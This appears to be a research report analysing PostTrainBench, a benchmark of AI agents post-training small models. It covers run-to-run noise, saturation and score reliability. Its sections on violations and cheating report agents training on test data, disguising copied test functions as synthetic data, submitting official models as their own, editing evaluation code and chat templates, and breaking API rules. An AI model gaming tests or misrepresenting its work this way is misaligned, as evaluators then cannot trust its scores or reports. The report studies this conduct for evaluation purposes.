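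Better judgement can mean choosing a better strategy or carrying out the same one with fewer mistakes, and the evidence on which matters more is mixed. Du and colleagues gave Claude Code only the part of RSI-Master that limits it to a fixed set of operations and keeps a permanent record of every experiment, without the workers or reviewers that suggest new directions. Its average score on Qwen3-4B rose from 43.7 to 51.3, most of the way to the full system's 54.5. The same addition did not help Codex CLI, which stayed at about 43. Disorderly execution seems to have been Claude Code's main problem in that experiment, but evidently not Codex CLI's.

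The effects of computing power and RL are even harder to separate. SFT suits a ten-hour limit, so an agent that avoids RL may be making a sensible choice. The few RL runs on record were too short to show what the method could achieve on AIME. To separate the two effects, the same agent would need to use each method with, say, ten GPU hours and then a thousand. The experiments discussed here don't include that comparison.

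The most detailed evidence on lock-in also comes from agents that are no longer the best. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for their experiments because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either varied too much between runs or contaminated their training data. In one of six trial runs on Qwen3-1.7B, Fable 5 reached 54% on HumanEval, compared with Opus 4.6's average of 32%. In another, on AIME, it spent about 72% of its time investigating why training was slow and had 83 minutes left for training and testing.

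## How much of a score can come from broken rules or from chance?

When PostTrainBench's judge catches an agent breaking the rules, the run scores no higher than an untrained model. A violation that the judge misses can raise the total by up to about five points. Chance also shifts the total, typically by two or three points when the same agent repeats all 28 tasks, and many of the gaps between leading agents are no larger than that.

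### Violations in version 1

Rank and colleagues found agents training on test data, submitting an official instruct model as their own work, and using the OpenAI API key for a forbidden purpose. The agents generally knew the rules and mentioned them in their runs, and they mostly looked for other datasets to train on. In one run, Claude noticed that the official Qwen3-1.7B was good at function calling, reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

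In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent in Codex CLI changed the evaluation program's code to raise its score, and Claude downloaded an official instruct model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then rewrote the instructions and added an automatic judge.

In tests of more agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, and eight of those flags were on HumanEval. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

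Most often, an agent loaded the test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times so that the model would memorise them. Other agents wrote test questions into their scripts and labelled them synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval functions and changed only their names, by adding a suffix. The filter from the Gemma run, which looked for exact function names, would have missed these copies.

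Some contamination may have been accidental. The public copy of BFCL has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it for three of the four target models. Opus 4.6 used a public collection of programming exercises that includes problems derived from HumanEval. Lambert reports in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that the developers of Tülu 3 found test questions in several popular open datasets, so an agent can break the rule unknowingly by using one.

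Two other violations followed long periods of failure. Kimi K2.5 could not get Qwen3-1.7B to produce anything but garbage, so it submitted the official instruct model and recorded the substitution in a comment in its script. After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with the OpenAI API. About seven hours in, after several failed attempts, it used the API for this anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of its context window by then.

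Agents also tampered with the prompt format. PostTrainBench's changelog for March 2026 lists five agents with runs that had to be repeated because the agent had edited the chat template.

### What the penalty does to a score

Losing a run's score to the penalty can lower an agent's total a lot. Opus 4.6 went through the tasks three times, which gave it 12 HumanEval runs, three for each target model. The judge never flagged its work on SmolLM3-3B. If each flag concerns a separate run, the judge rejected eight of the nine HumanEval runs on the other three target models. The four remaining runs must have scored roughly 40% to 50% to produce the published average of 24.7%. If Opus 4.6 had done that well in all 12 runs without cheating, its total would have been about two points higher.

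A violation that goes unnoticed raises the score. Raising one target model from its base score to the official score on one test adds about 1.6 points to the total on average. Memorisation can add more, since a target model that answered every GPQA question correctly would add about five points. A perfect score would look suspicious because the official models average 36% on that test, but a partial leak would be much harder to notice.

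Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that leaked answers can raise scores substantially. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers on the web. When the company blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test sets, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

### How reliable is the judge?

The judge is also an agent, GPT-5.1 Codex in Codex CLI. It reads the code from a run and decides whether the agent being evaluated trained on test data and whether it used a forbidden model. The judge's instructions are to treat unclear overlap with the test data as a violation, but also to clear the agent if the arguments against contamination outweigh those for it. They include nothing about misuse of the API. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss violations or flag honest runs.

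*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how consistent such judges are. It gave seven agents machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of the runs, and neither was significantly more lenient towards agents from its own developer. But on a task with random labels, where an honest agent would report that there was nothing to learn, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%.

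PostTrainBench's judge probably has a harder task than BaitBench's judges, because it has to infer contamination from the code, while they could see how far each score fell on the hidden test.

### Training data modelled on the test

Agents may read the test questions but may not train on them, which leaves many cases unclear. Suppose the question about the train from the first section were part of a test. Copying it into the training data would clearly break the rules, even with a new departure time. Training on an independent collection of arithmetic problems would be fine. It is less clear whether the agent could train on 500 new problems about time differences that it wrote after seeing its model get the question wrong.

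Rank and colleagues count similar cases as contamination. Opus 4.6 looked up by number the BFCL questions its model had failed and generated examples that addressed those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench files and wrote training data to match the test's themes and grading criteria.

Engineers routinely study a model's errors, and the AutoTrainess system described earlier has its agent do so after every test. But engineers normally use a separate set of development questions for this and save the test for the end. PostTrainBench supplies only the test, so an agent must set aside its own development questions to learn from errors without using the test.

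PostTrainBench also assigns agents to train on the test task, which counts as a distortion elsewhere. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a game-theoretic study of model rankings, examines how companies inflate their scores by putting post-training resources into improvements specific to one benchmark, which it calls "training on the test task". PostTrainBench forbids only training on the test data, and there will always be disputed cases because the rule has to separate the two.

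### Do more capable agents cheat more?

Rank and colleagues note that Opus 4.6 had both the highest total and the most flags. They conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to exploit a benchmark. They also expect violations to become harder to detect as agents improve.

*To Train or To Game*, a blog post about the paper, blames the task instead. It argues that agents have to maximise a single number when the easiest way to raise it is often illegitimate, and that they are penalised only afterwards. It suggests telling agents about the penalty in advance. The instructions in version 1 list the rules but don't mention the judge or the penalty. The penalty also does little to deter an agent that is likely to fail anyway, because a flagged run scores the same as a failed one, so Kimi K2.5 had nothing to lose by submitting the official model.

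The instructions explicitly distinguish improving a model from gaming the test, and agents repeated this distinction in their own notes. Even Opus 4.6 received no flag in about 70 of its 84 runs. The post's claim that the distinction is not meaningful for agents therefore goes too far.

Stating the rules more explicitly may not help much either. Prasad and colleagues added a warning against shortcuts to half of their runs, and the average cheating rate fell only from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4's rate fell sharply, from 62% to 38%, while Opus 4.6's fell slightly, from 79% to 73%. They did not announce a penalty, so the blog post's proposal remains untested.

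The PostTrainBench counts show that agents differ in how often they break rules. Opus 4.6 was flagged in about 14% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 84, a difference too large to be luck. Ability doesn't explain this difference, because these were the two highest-scoring agents in the March paper. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3 but broke rules on four different benchmarks in 28 runs, a rate of at least 14%. Opus 4.6 has the most flags partly because it had three times as many runs. With only six agents in the audit, a link between ability and cheating is little more than a guess.

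Evidence from other studies is mixed. NIST cites a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models tasks that could be passed only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. In BaitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 58% of the runs that included the warning, so its clean record in PostTrainBench does not mean that it avoids cheating in general.

Results from late 2026, however, suggest that how often a model cheats now depends more on how its developer trains it than on how capable it is. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and models from several other developers were above 10%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each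 AI model ‘cheats’* reports that in another test, from the Center for AI Safety, the rates were 11% for Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok.

### Noise in a single test score

Even an honest score depends partly on luck, most of all on AIME, where one more correct answer out of 30 moves the total by 0.19 points. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a model's score on these questions and its score on an endless supply of similar ones:

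standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

At 10% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 30), or 5.5 points. A model that would solve 10% of such problems in the long run could easily score 3% or 17%. GPQA has almost the same weight in the total but has 448 questions, so its standard error at 30% accuracy is 2.2 points.

Scores also vary between runs of the same model on the same test, because models usually generate tokens with some randomness. Lambert reports that researchers developing the language model Olmo 3 tested 14 models three times each. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.54 on AIME 2024, with the AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. As a rule of thumb, he treats a gap of about one point between two companies' published scores as noise.

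AIME scores vary much less by chance when they are averaged over more attempts. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged over 32 attempts and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) used eight attempts and found standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points. Some later versions of PostTrainBench repeat evaluations because of this variation.

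Repeating the test doesn't remove the luck in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ran one fine-tuning recipe several times and changed only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values for LoRA. The variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error for its 1,000-question test, which is ±3.4 points. *Projected Distillation* (2026) also found more variation between training runs than between repeated tests of one model. But the amount of variation depends on the method, since three training runs in *Consensus as Privileged Context* differed by only about 0.3 points.

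An agent on PostTrainBench faces both kinds of noise when it decides what to try next. If its third version beats the second by two points on HumanEval, it can't tell whether the gain came from the new data or a lucky seed. Training each version several times would help it find out, but would use up much of the ten hours.

### Choosing a model on the test that scores it

An agent can choose its final version of a model by its score on the real test. Suppose it has 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 10% on AIME, and their scores are independent. The best of them will score a little over 20% on average, at least ten points above its true accuracy. If this happened for all four target models, and the official scores included the whole gain, the total would rise by about 2.3 points.

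The real effect is probably smaller. The 20 versions answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so their scores are not independent. PostTrainBench also tests the submitted model again, which removes the luck in one particular set of answers. But a second run on the same 30 questions can't show whether the model happens to do better on those questions than it would on others.

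The standard remedy is to choose a model using one set of questions and score it on another, as *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system for automated research, goes further and uses one set of hidden data to guide the search and another to pick the final model.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) gives an extreme example of overfitting. A coding agent had to find a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on a much larger set. It had results from six models and could see its prediction error on them after every attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

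That agent was fitting its method to only six models. Machine learning researchers routinely reuse validation data, and the damage is often modest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tries to explain why the gap between validation results and true performance stays small when it could in principle be large. On PostTrainBench, the risk of overfitting should be greatest for AIME and much lower for GPQA.

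### The spread between complete runs

Agents also make different decisions from run to run, and this probably affects scores more than the noise in testing does. Rank and colleagues ran each leading agent three times. Among the top six, the standard deviation of BFCL scores ranged from 18 points for Opus 4.6 to 51 points for GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

One agent averaged 30.8% on BFCL, with a standard deviation of 51 points. Those figures would result if one run in three scored about 89% and the other two received the base score of 1.5%. Some of those base scores were presumably penalties, since this agent repeatedly trained on the mislabelled BFCL data. Much of the apparent randomness on BFCL may therefore come from whether a run counted. Each extra BFCL run that counts adds about 1.6 points to the total for that pass through the tasks.

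Totals are steadier because they combine 28 runs. For the ten agents with three passes in the March paper, the standard deviation of the total ranged from 0.8 to 4.5 points, and a typical value was 2.5. (For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, Rank and colleagues give 2.5 in one place and 8.3 in another, but 2.5 fits the spread on the individual tests much better.)

Scores on other agent benchmarks also vary between runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents speed up programs, an agent's result on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs, while its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. Only agents with similar scores swapped places in the ranking. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent setups ten times each on software repair tasks and concluded that differences of two or three points between single runs are often noise.

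### Which gaps are too small to interpret

These figures allow a rough test of the PostTrainBench rankings. If one pass has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two agents with three passes each has a standard error of

2.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 2.0 points

A gap needs to be about twice that, or about 4 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold rises to about 6 points if one agent had three passes and the other had one, and to about 7 if each had one. The table applies these thresholds to some of this report's comparisons, assuming that the July agents had three passes each and that their scores varied as much as those of the earlier agents.

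| Comparison | Gap | Needed | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (March) | 1.6 | 4 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max (March) | 3.5 | 4 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (March) | 6.1 | 4 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (March) | 13.3 | 6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max in Codex CLI and in OpenCode | 12.0 | 6 | Yes |
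| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 (July) | 1.2 | 4 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | 3.3 | 4 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 (July) | 7.6 | 4 | Yes |

Agents have clearly improved from one generation to the next, but the order of the leaders at any one time is mostly due to chance. If five equally good agents each had three passes, chance alone would spread their averages over about 3.4 points. The top five agents in March spanned 3.5 points.

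Sol's July lead over Opus 4.8 came from BFCL, the test on which results vary most. Opus 4.8 scored 47% there, the average an agent would get if half its runs scored in the nineties and the other half received the base score. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were so close behind Opus 4.8 that the order of these three is not meaningful.

Small gains from a better scaffold could also be due to chance. AutoTrainess added 3.7 points to GPT-5.4's total in Codex CLI. If each total came from a single pass, that gain alone would not be convincing. But AutoTrainess also improved the results of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and of GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, and three gains in the same direction are much less likely to be luck.

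More runs would settle some of these questions, but close comparisons need many. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents whose true performance differed only slightly. With three runs each, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws, and detecting even the widest gap would have taken about 20 runs of each. On PostTrainBench, two agents that truly differed by 3.3 points would need nine or ten passes each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an agent as expensive as Opus 4.6, that would cost roughly $12,000 to $16,000.

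## How does a post-training benchmark saturate?

A benchmark built from several tests saturates one test at a time. By July 2026, the best agents had outscored the official instruct models on BFCL, PostTrainBench's function-calling test, but had closed only about a fifth to a third of their gap with those models in competition mathematics. The benchmark still looked far from saturated, since the best overall score was 36.2, compared with 51.1 for the official models.

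### Three meanings of saturation

People usually call a benchmark saturated when scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the word for scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

The practical maximum can be lower than 100%, because tests contain errors. Clark considers SWE-bench, in which models fix real software problems, effectively saturated at 93.9%. He compares it to ImageNet, an image recognition test in which about 6% of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous. OpenAI found that flaws and contamination had made one version of SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified, uninformative, and encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If the broken tasks reject every correct solution, a flawless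 programmer would score around 70%, and a much higher score would be a reason to look for leaked answers.

Others call a benchmark saturated when AI systems match the human reference, whatever its score. PostTrainBench's reference is the official instruct models, which solve only 29% of the AIME problems, so an agent could match that score with most of the problems still unsolved.

In the strictest sense, a benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. The leaders' scores are so close that chance could explain their order. This can happen at any score. If every agent scored 20% on AIME, the test would be useless for ranking them, even with 80% of the scale unused.

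### BFCL, the test that some agents finished and others failed

The official instruct models, which serve as the human reference, average 85% on BFCL. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 94% and the TrainExplorer system 92%. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 97%, using AutoTrainess, a set of instructions and tools from Yu and colleagues. All three beat the human reference and were close to the maximum. The gap between Sol and AutoTrainess changes the total score by less than 0.2 points.

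Kimi K3, however, averaged 10%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 stayed at the base models' score of 1.5%. *TrainExplorer* lists nine general-purpose agents, which closed between 0% and 111% of the gap between the base and official models on BFCL. On HumanEval, the test with the next widest range, the best and worst agents were 62% of the gap apart. BFCL therefore separated agents more than any other test, so it was far from saturated in the strict sense.

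BFCL probably wasn't separating the agents by skill. Kimi K3 had the best score of the nine on AIME, GSM8K, ArenaHard-Writing and HealthBench-Easy, and the second best on HumanEval. An agent that can do this should be able to teach a model to write a function call in the right format. Across the nine agents, the correlation between the BFCL score and the combined score on the other six tests is 0.01. Nine agents are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

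A better explanation is that many BFCL runs didn't count and so received the base model's score. Grok 4.5's average equals the base average to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if its target models had learned anything. Kimi K3's average of 9.67% is what twelve runs would produce if one scored close to 100% and the rest received the base score.

We can't tell from the averages whether these runs failed or broke the rules. Either way, scores on the test had become nearly binary, with most runs that counted scoring in the nineties and the rest scoring almost nothing.

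If every run had counted, BFCL would have added about 7 points to each agent's total (0.0746 × 95) without affecting the ranking. An average can hide this kind of saturation in one test. Here, the total would still have had plenty of room to rise because the other six tests carry more than 92% of the weight.

AutoTrainess, for example, had the highest BFCL score in the table but a total of only 26.9, 7.2 points of which came from BFCL. The models it trained averaged 1.67% on AIME, no better than the base models. AutoTrainess checks the test's format early, which probably helps most on BFCL, where getting the format right is most of the task.

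### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

PostTrainBench moved to version 1.1 in July 2026 and to version 1.2 on 30 September. Version 1.1 kept the seven tests, the four target models, the weights and both reference scores, so its totals are on the same scale as those from March.

Version 1.2 dropped BFCL and kept the other six tests. The title of the developers' announcement, which *RSI-Prime* cites, suggests that the reason was reliability rather than saturation: "PostTrainBench v1.2: More Reliable Scores and Verdicts". BFCL had been the least reliable of the seven tests, with scores that could swing by dozens of points between runs of the same agent. A title is weak evidence for the reason behind one particular change, but the removal of BFCL doesn't prove that agents had solved function calling.

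The new version also changed how PostTrainBench checks and scores runs. Four judges now examine the record of each run, up from one in version 1. The AIME scores are averages over more than one attempt at the test. Several agents score exactly 21.0% with Qwen3-4B, which is 6.3 out of 30 problems, and an average of exactly 6.3 requires at least ten attempts.

The new weights are 0.2448 for AIME, 0.2427 for GPQA, 0.1990 for HealthBench-Easy, 0.1147 for HumanEval, 0.1011 for GSM8K and 0.0976 for ArenaHard-Writing. They match the old weights divided by 0.9254, which is what remains after subtracting BFCL's 0.0746 from 1. An older total therefore converts to the new weighting with a simple formula:

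total without BFCL = (total − 0.0746 × BFCL score) / 0.9254

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives (36.23 − 7.04) / 0.9254, or 31.5. The table applies the formula to the nine general-purpose agents that *TrainExplorer* lists under version 1.1.

| Agent's model | Scaffold | BFCL | Total under version 1.1 | Total without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 94.4 | 36.2 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 47.1 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
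| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 9.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 47.9 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 76.9 | 28.6 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 56.1 | 27.2 | 24.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | Cursor | 1.5 | 23.5 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 63.6 | 22.0 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 23.6 | 19.0 | 18.6 |

Removing BFCL, which has the smallest weight of the seven tests, reverses the order of the top three agents. It also reverses the order of the agents in fifth to seventh place, moving Grok 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

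Kimi K3 leads Sol by 2.3 points in the last column, but a lead of less than about 4 points could plausibly be luck, so Kimi K3 may not have been the best agent in July. The top four agents were indistinguishable on the remaining tests but clearly ahead of lower-ranked agents.

Removing BFCL also lowers the TrainExplorer system's total from 39.0 to 34.7 and shrinks its lead over Kimi K3 in plain Claude Code from 7.1 points to 1.0.

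Without BFCL, PostTrainBench no longer tests whether an agent can train a model to use tools. Its six remaining tests cover mathematics, science questions, writing, health advice and code.

### How close agents are to the human reference

The same formula puts the official instruct models at 48.4 and the untouched base models at 8.0. Under version 1.2, Claude Opus 5.5 has a total of 43.8 over all four target models. It has therefore closed 89% of the gap:

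(43.8 − 8.0) / (48.4 − 8.0) = 0.89

The best general-purpose agent in July, Kimi K3, had closed 64% of the gap on the same six tests. Some of the difference may come from the new judges and the repeated testing, but probably not most of it.

Most of the remaining gap between Opus 5.5 and the official versions is on Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the four target models, where Opus 5.5 scores 47.8 and the official version 61.2. Given overall averages of 43.8 for Opus 5.5 and 48.4 for the official versions, Opus 5.5 must average about 42.5 on the other three models (the smaller Qwen model, SmolLM and Gemma), where the official versions average 44.1. So it has almost caught up on those three taken together.

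Opus 5.5's result may understate its ability. With Qwen3-4B it averages 68% on GSM8K, where most of the leading agents exceed 90%, so some of its runs probably received the base score. This is clearer for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, which scored 36.59% on HumanEval, identical to the base model's score. Opus 5 reached 82.5% in another scaffold, Locus, a difference worth 5.3 points of the total for Qwen3-4B. Removing BFCL evidently did not solve the problem of runs that don't count.

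Combining the best score on each test with Qwen3-4B, whether achieved by an agent or by Alibaba, gives a lower bound on the room above the human reference. The combined total is 63.8, only 2.6 points above the official model. Higher scores may well be possible, but nobody in these results has demonstrated them. An agent could therefore be near the practical limit while still a third of the scale below the maximum score.

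### Which tests still separate the leaders

The totals for Qwen3-4B combine tests that are saturated to very different degrees. The table shows the best and fifth-best scores on each test, taken from the version 1.2 results that *RSI-Prime* lists for twelve agents, including its own. When the two scores are close, the test no longer does much to distinguish the top agents.

| Target benchmark | Base model | Official instruct model | Best agent | Fifth-best agent |
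|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.9 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval | 36.6 | 77.4 | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 3.4 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 85.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 13.4 | 52.7 | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| GPQA | 13.4 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 21.0 |

GSM8K is saturated in every sense. The leaders score near the maximum, within about three points of the official model, and almost level with one another. On HumanEval, the leaders have passed the official model. First and fifth place are four points apart, which is not much more than the standard error of a single score, about three points on 164 problems.

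On GPQA, the five best agents are within 1.2 points of one another, but all are at least six points below the official model. Similarly, on AIME, four agents from two companies score exactly 21.0%, and the best agent has only half the official score. Agents seem to have reached a common limit on both tests. That limit may disappear as soon as one agent finds a better method, so these tests could become informative again, whereas GSM8K is unlikely to.

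ArenaHard-Writing and HealthBench-Easy still separate the leading agents, although the best agents have passed the official model on both. HealthBench-Easy now has much the same role that BFCL used to have. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.9 points in the total for Qwen3-4B, and 2.2 of those points come from HealthBench-Easy. The lead therefore mostly reflects skill at producing health advice that GPT-5-mini's grading criteria reward, rather than skill at post-training in general.

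The gap to the official model depends on other tests. Taking the best agent's score on each of the six tests would give a total of 55.7, only two points above Fable 5.1's 53.7. Nearly all of the remaining gap to the official model's 63.8 is in AIME, with a small part in GPQA. As the easier tests saturate, further gains in the total will have to come mainly from competition mathematics.

### Training an agent for the test

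Scores also rise because developers train agents specifically for post-training work. AutoTrainess supplied human experience as instructions, while *RSI-Prime* trained it into the agent's model, GLM-5.3, using records of successful post-training runs. Its results suggest that a fairly small collection of records is enough.

The team built the collection from existing tests on Hugging Face, in research papers and in code repositories. The tests fall into seven categories, including mathematics, code, tool use and following instructions. The team turned each one into a task with the same form as PostTrainBench's, with a target model, a limited budget and a score to raise. Before using a task, they checked that the scoring program accepted good answers, rejected bad ones and ran properly on the actual machine.

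Agents then worked on the tasks while a separate supervisor watched for crashes and early stops. The system resumed interrupted runs with the time they had left. The team kept 350 runs that closed enough of the gap and passed PostTrainBench's four judges. These runs include the experiments that failed along the way.

The available annotations cover 90,738 decisions in these successful runs. Evaluation and diagnosis account for 38% of the decisions, and data preparation for 27%. GLM-5.3 itself assessed each decision three times, and by majority vote it rated 92% of them good. The share rated poor was highest for attempts to make code run more efficiently (17%) and choices of data sources (13%).

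The team compared several ways of using these records, all with Qwen3-4B as the target model:

| Training of GLM-5.3 | Share of training tokens used | Total under version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6 |
| All of the agent's messages | 100% | 45.6 |
| Leaving out messages with failed commands | 89% | 45.1 |
| Only steps judged important | 77% | 43.2 |
| Leaving out messages with poor decisions | 75% | 48.2 |

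Most of the gain came from plain imitation: training on everything added 9 points, and removing the poor decisions added another 2.6. The second gain is small for a comparison of only six tasks, but the score rose on all six, so it is probably not just luck. The weak result for "important" steps makes sense, since an important decision can still be a bad one to copy.

Training moved GLM-5.3 from below GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 to fourth place among the twelve agents, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5. Its 26.7% on AIME was the highest of the twelve. The agents use different scaffolds, so the exact rank means little, but the improvement is large for a model trained on data from 350 runs.

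*RSI-Prime* discloses that its training data contain material related to HumanEval, one of the six tests. HumanEval rose from 79.3% to 83.5%, which adds only about half a point to the total. Even if the overlap explained all of that rise, a gain of 11.2 points would remain. With training on all the messages, which contained the same material, the HumanEval score fell slightly.

The training tasks' close resemblance to the test matters more. PostTrainBench's rules restrict what an agent does with its target model, but they don't stop a developer from training the agent on hundreds of similar assignments. The earlier complaint about "training on the test task" then applies to the agent instead of the model it produces.

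Training on these records isn't cheating, and the agent does train better models afterwards. But the main results all come from PostTrainBench, so they can't show whether the agent has become better at training models in general or mainly at ten-hour runs with a known test. If other developers train their agents on similar records, which seems likely, the agents' scores will rise and probably converge. The benchmark would then distinguish less between agents, even if they still differed greatly in skill at other kinds of training work.

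### How quickly a whole benchmark can fill up

CORE-Bench, which tests another part of research, reproducing published results, went from difficult to solved in 15 months. An agent receives a paper's code, installs the software it needs, runs the code and answers questions about the output. Clark reports that in September 2024 the best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored about 21.5% on the hardest set of tasks. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's authors declared it solved.

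The best score on MLE-bench, the set of Kaggle competitions, started at a similar level but had reached only 64.4% after 16 months. The slower rise probably has to do with the tasks. In CORE-Bench, the paper's own code produces the answer, so an agent that gets the code to run has done most of the work. In MLE-bench, an agent with working code still has to make better predictions than most of the competition's entrants.

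PostTrainBench contains both kinds of test. BFCL resembled CORE-Bench, because an agent was nearly finished once it had a working training script and the right format. AIME is more like a Kaggle competition.

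## What does success on a single target say about automated AI development?

Agents have beaten the official instruct models on several PostTrainBench tests using a tiny fraction of the developers' computing power. An agent that does this can clearly improve one measurable skill of a small model. People disagree about how much closer this brings us to AI systems that develop other AI systems without human help, because an AI company's post-training has many goals and no single test defines success.

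### Where agents beat the developers

Rank and colleagues highlighted three wins in March 2026:

| Target model | Target benchmark | Agent | Official instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | BFCL | 89 | 67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | BFCL | 91 | 84 |
| Gemma-3-4B | GPQA | 33 | 31 |

The 89% warrants some caution because GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that produced it, trained three of the four target models on BFCL's mislabelled test questions. The judge presumably cleared this particular run, since a flagged run would have received the base score. The general finding still holds, because GPT-5.6 Sol later averaged 94% on BFCL over all four target models, nine points above the official versions.

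The GPQA win could easily be luck. The lead is two points, and a score near 32% on 448 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Agents also made around 40 attempts at this pair in the March paper, counting repeated runs. If just five of those attempts had produced models as good as Google's, the best of the five would have scored between 33% and 34% on average.

By November, agents had also outscored the official Qwen3-4B by five to nine points in writing, programming and health advice. So their wins are no longer limited to function calling, which mostly requires learning a format.

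### What the agent can leave out

A developer that wants one model to call functions, chat, reason and write code has to divide the training data among these skills, and examples that help one may harm another. An agent working only on BFCL avoids this conflict because every training example can be a function call. It can keep training until the BFCL score stops rising, even if the model gets worse at everything else.

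Rank and colleagues state that ten hours of training for BFCL alone make a model less general, but they didn't measure the loss. They could do so cheaply by testing each of an agent's 28 models on the six tests it wasn't trained for. At 15 minutes per run, the 168 runs would take 42 GPU hours and cost $105 to $126 at the prices they quote.

The results might not be as bad as expected. A model trained for GSM8K could even score higher on GPQA just by learning to finish its answers in a readable form. The worst losses may be in skills that none of the seven tests covers, such as handling other languages.

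Fine-tuning on varied data, at least, need not reduce a model's general knowledge. *LLMs training other LLMs* (Clark, 2026) describes Covenant-72B, an open model with 72 billion weights. Its developers made ordinary web text about a quarter of the data in the last stage of pretraining, to stop the model from forgetting what it had learned. They later fine-tuned it for conversation on about 15 billion tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 67.1 to 67.4. But conversation data are varied, and fine-tuning on thousands of near-identical function calls would probably preserve a model's other abilities much less well.

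The target models are base models, which have hardly any safety training to lose and continue harmful text as readily as any other text. An agent has no reason to teach them to refuse dangerous requests if the score doesn't depend on that. The health test, HealthBench-Easy, leaves out conversations with more than two criteria that deduct points, and those criteria presumably penalise harmful or misleading advice. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model covers the right points than that it avoids dangerous mistakes.

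### What a full post-training project adds

Rank and colleagues decide what to aim for, the most open question, before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses Epoch AI's classification of AI development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. On PostTrainBench, an agent does the middle four, but it never has to choose a goal or convince colleagues that a result is worth acting on.

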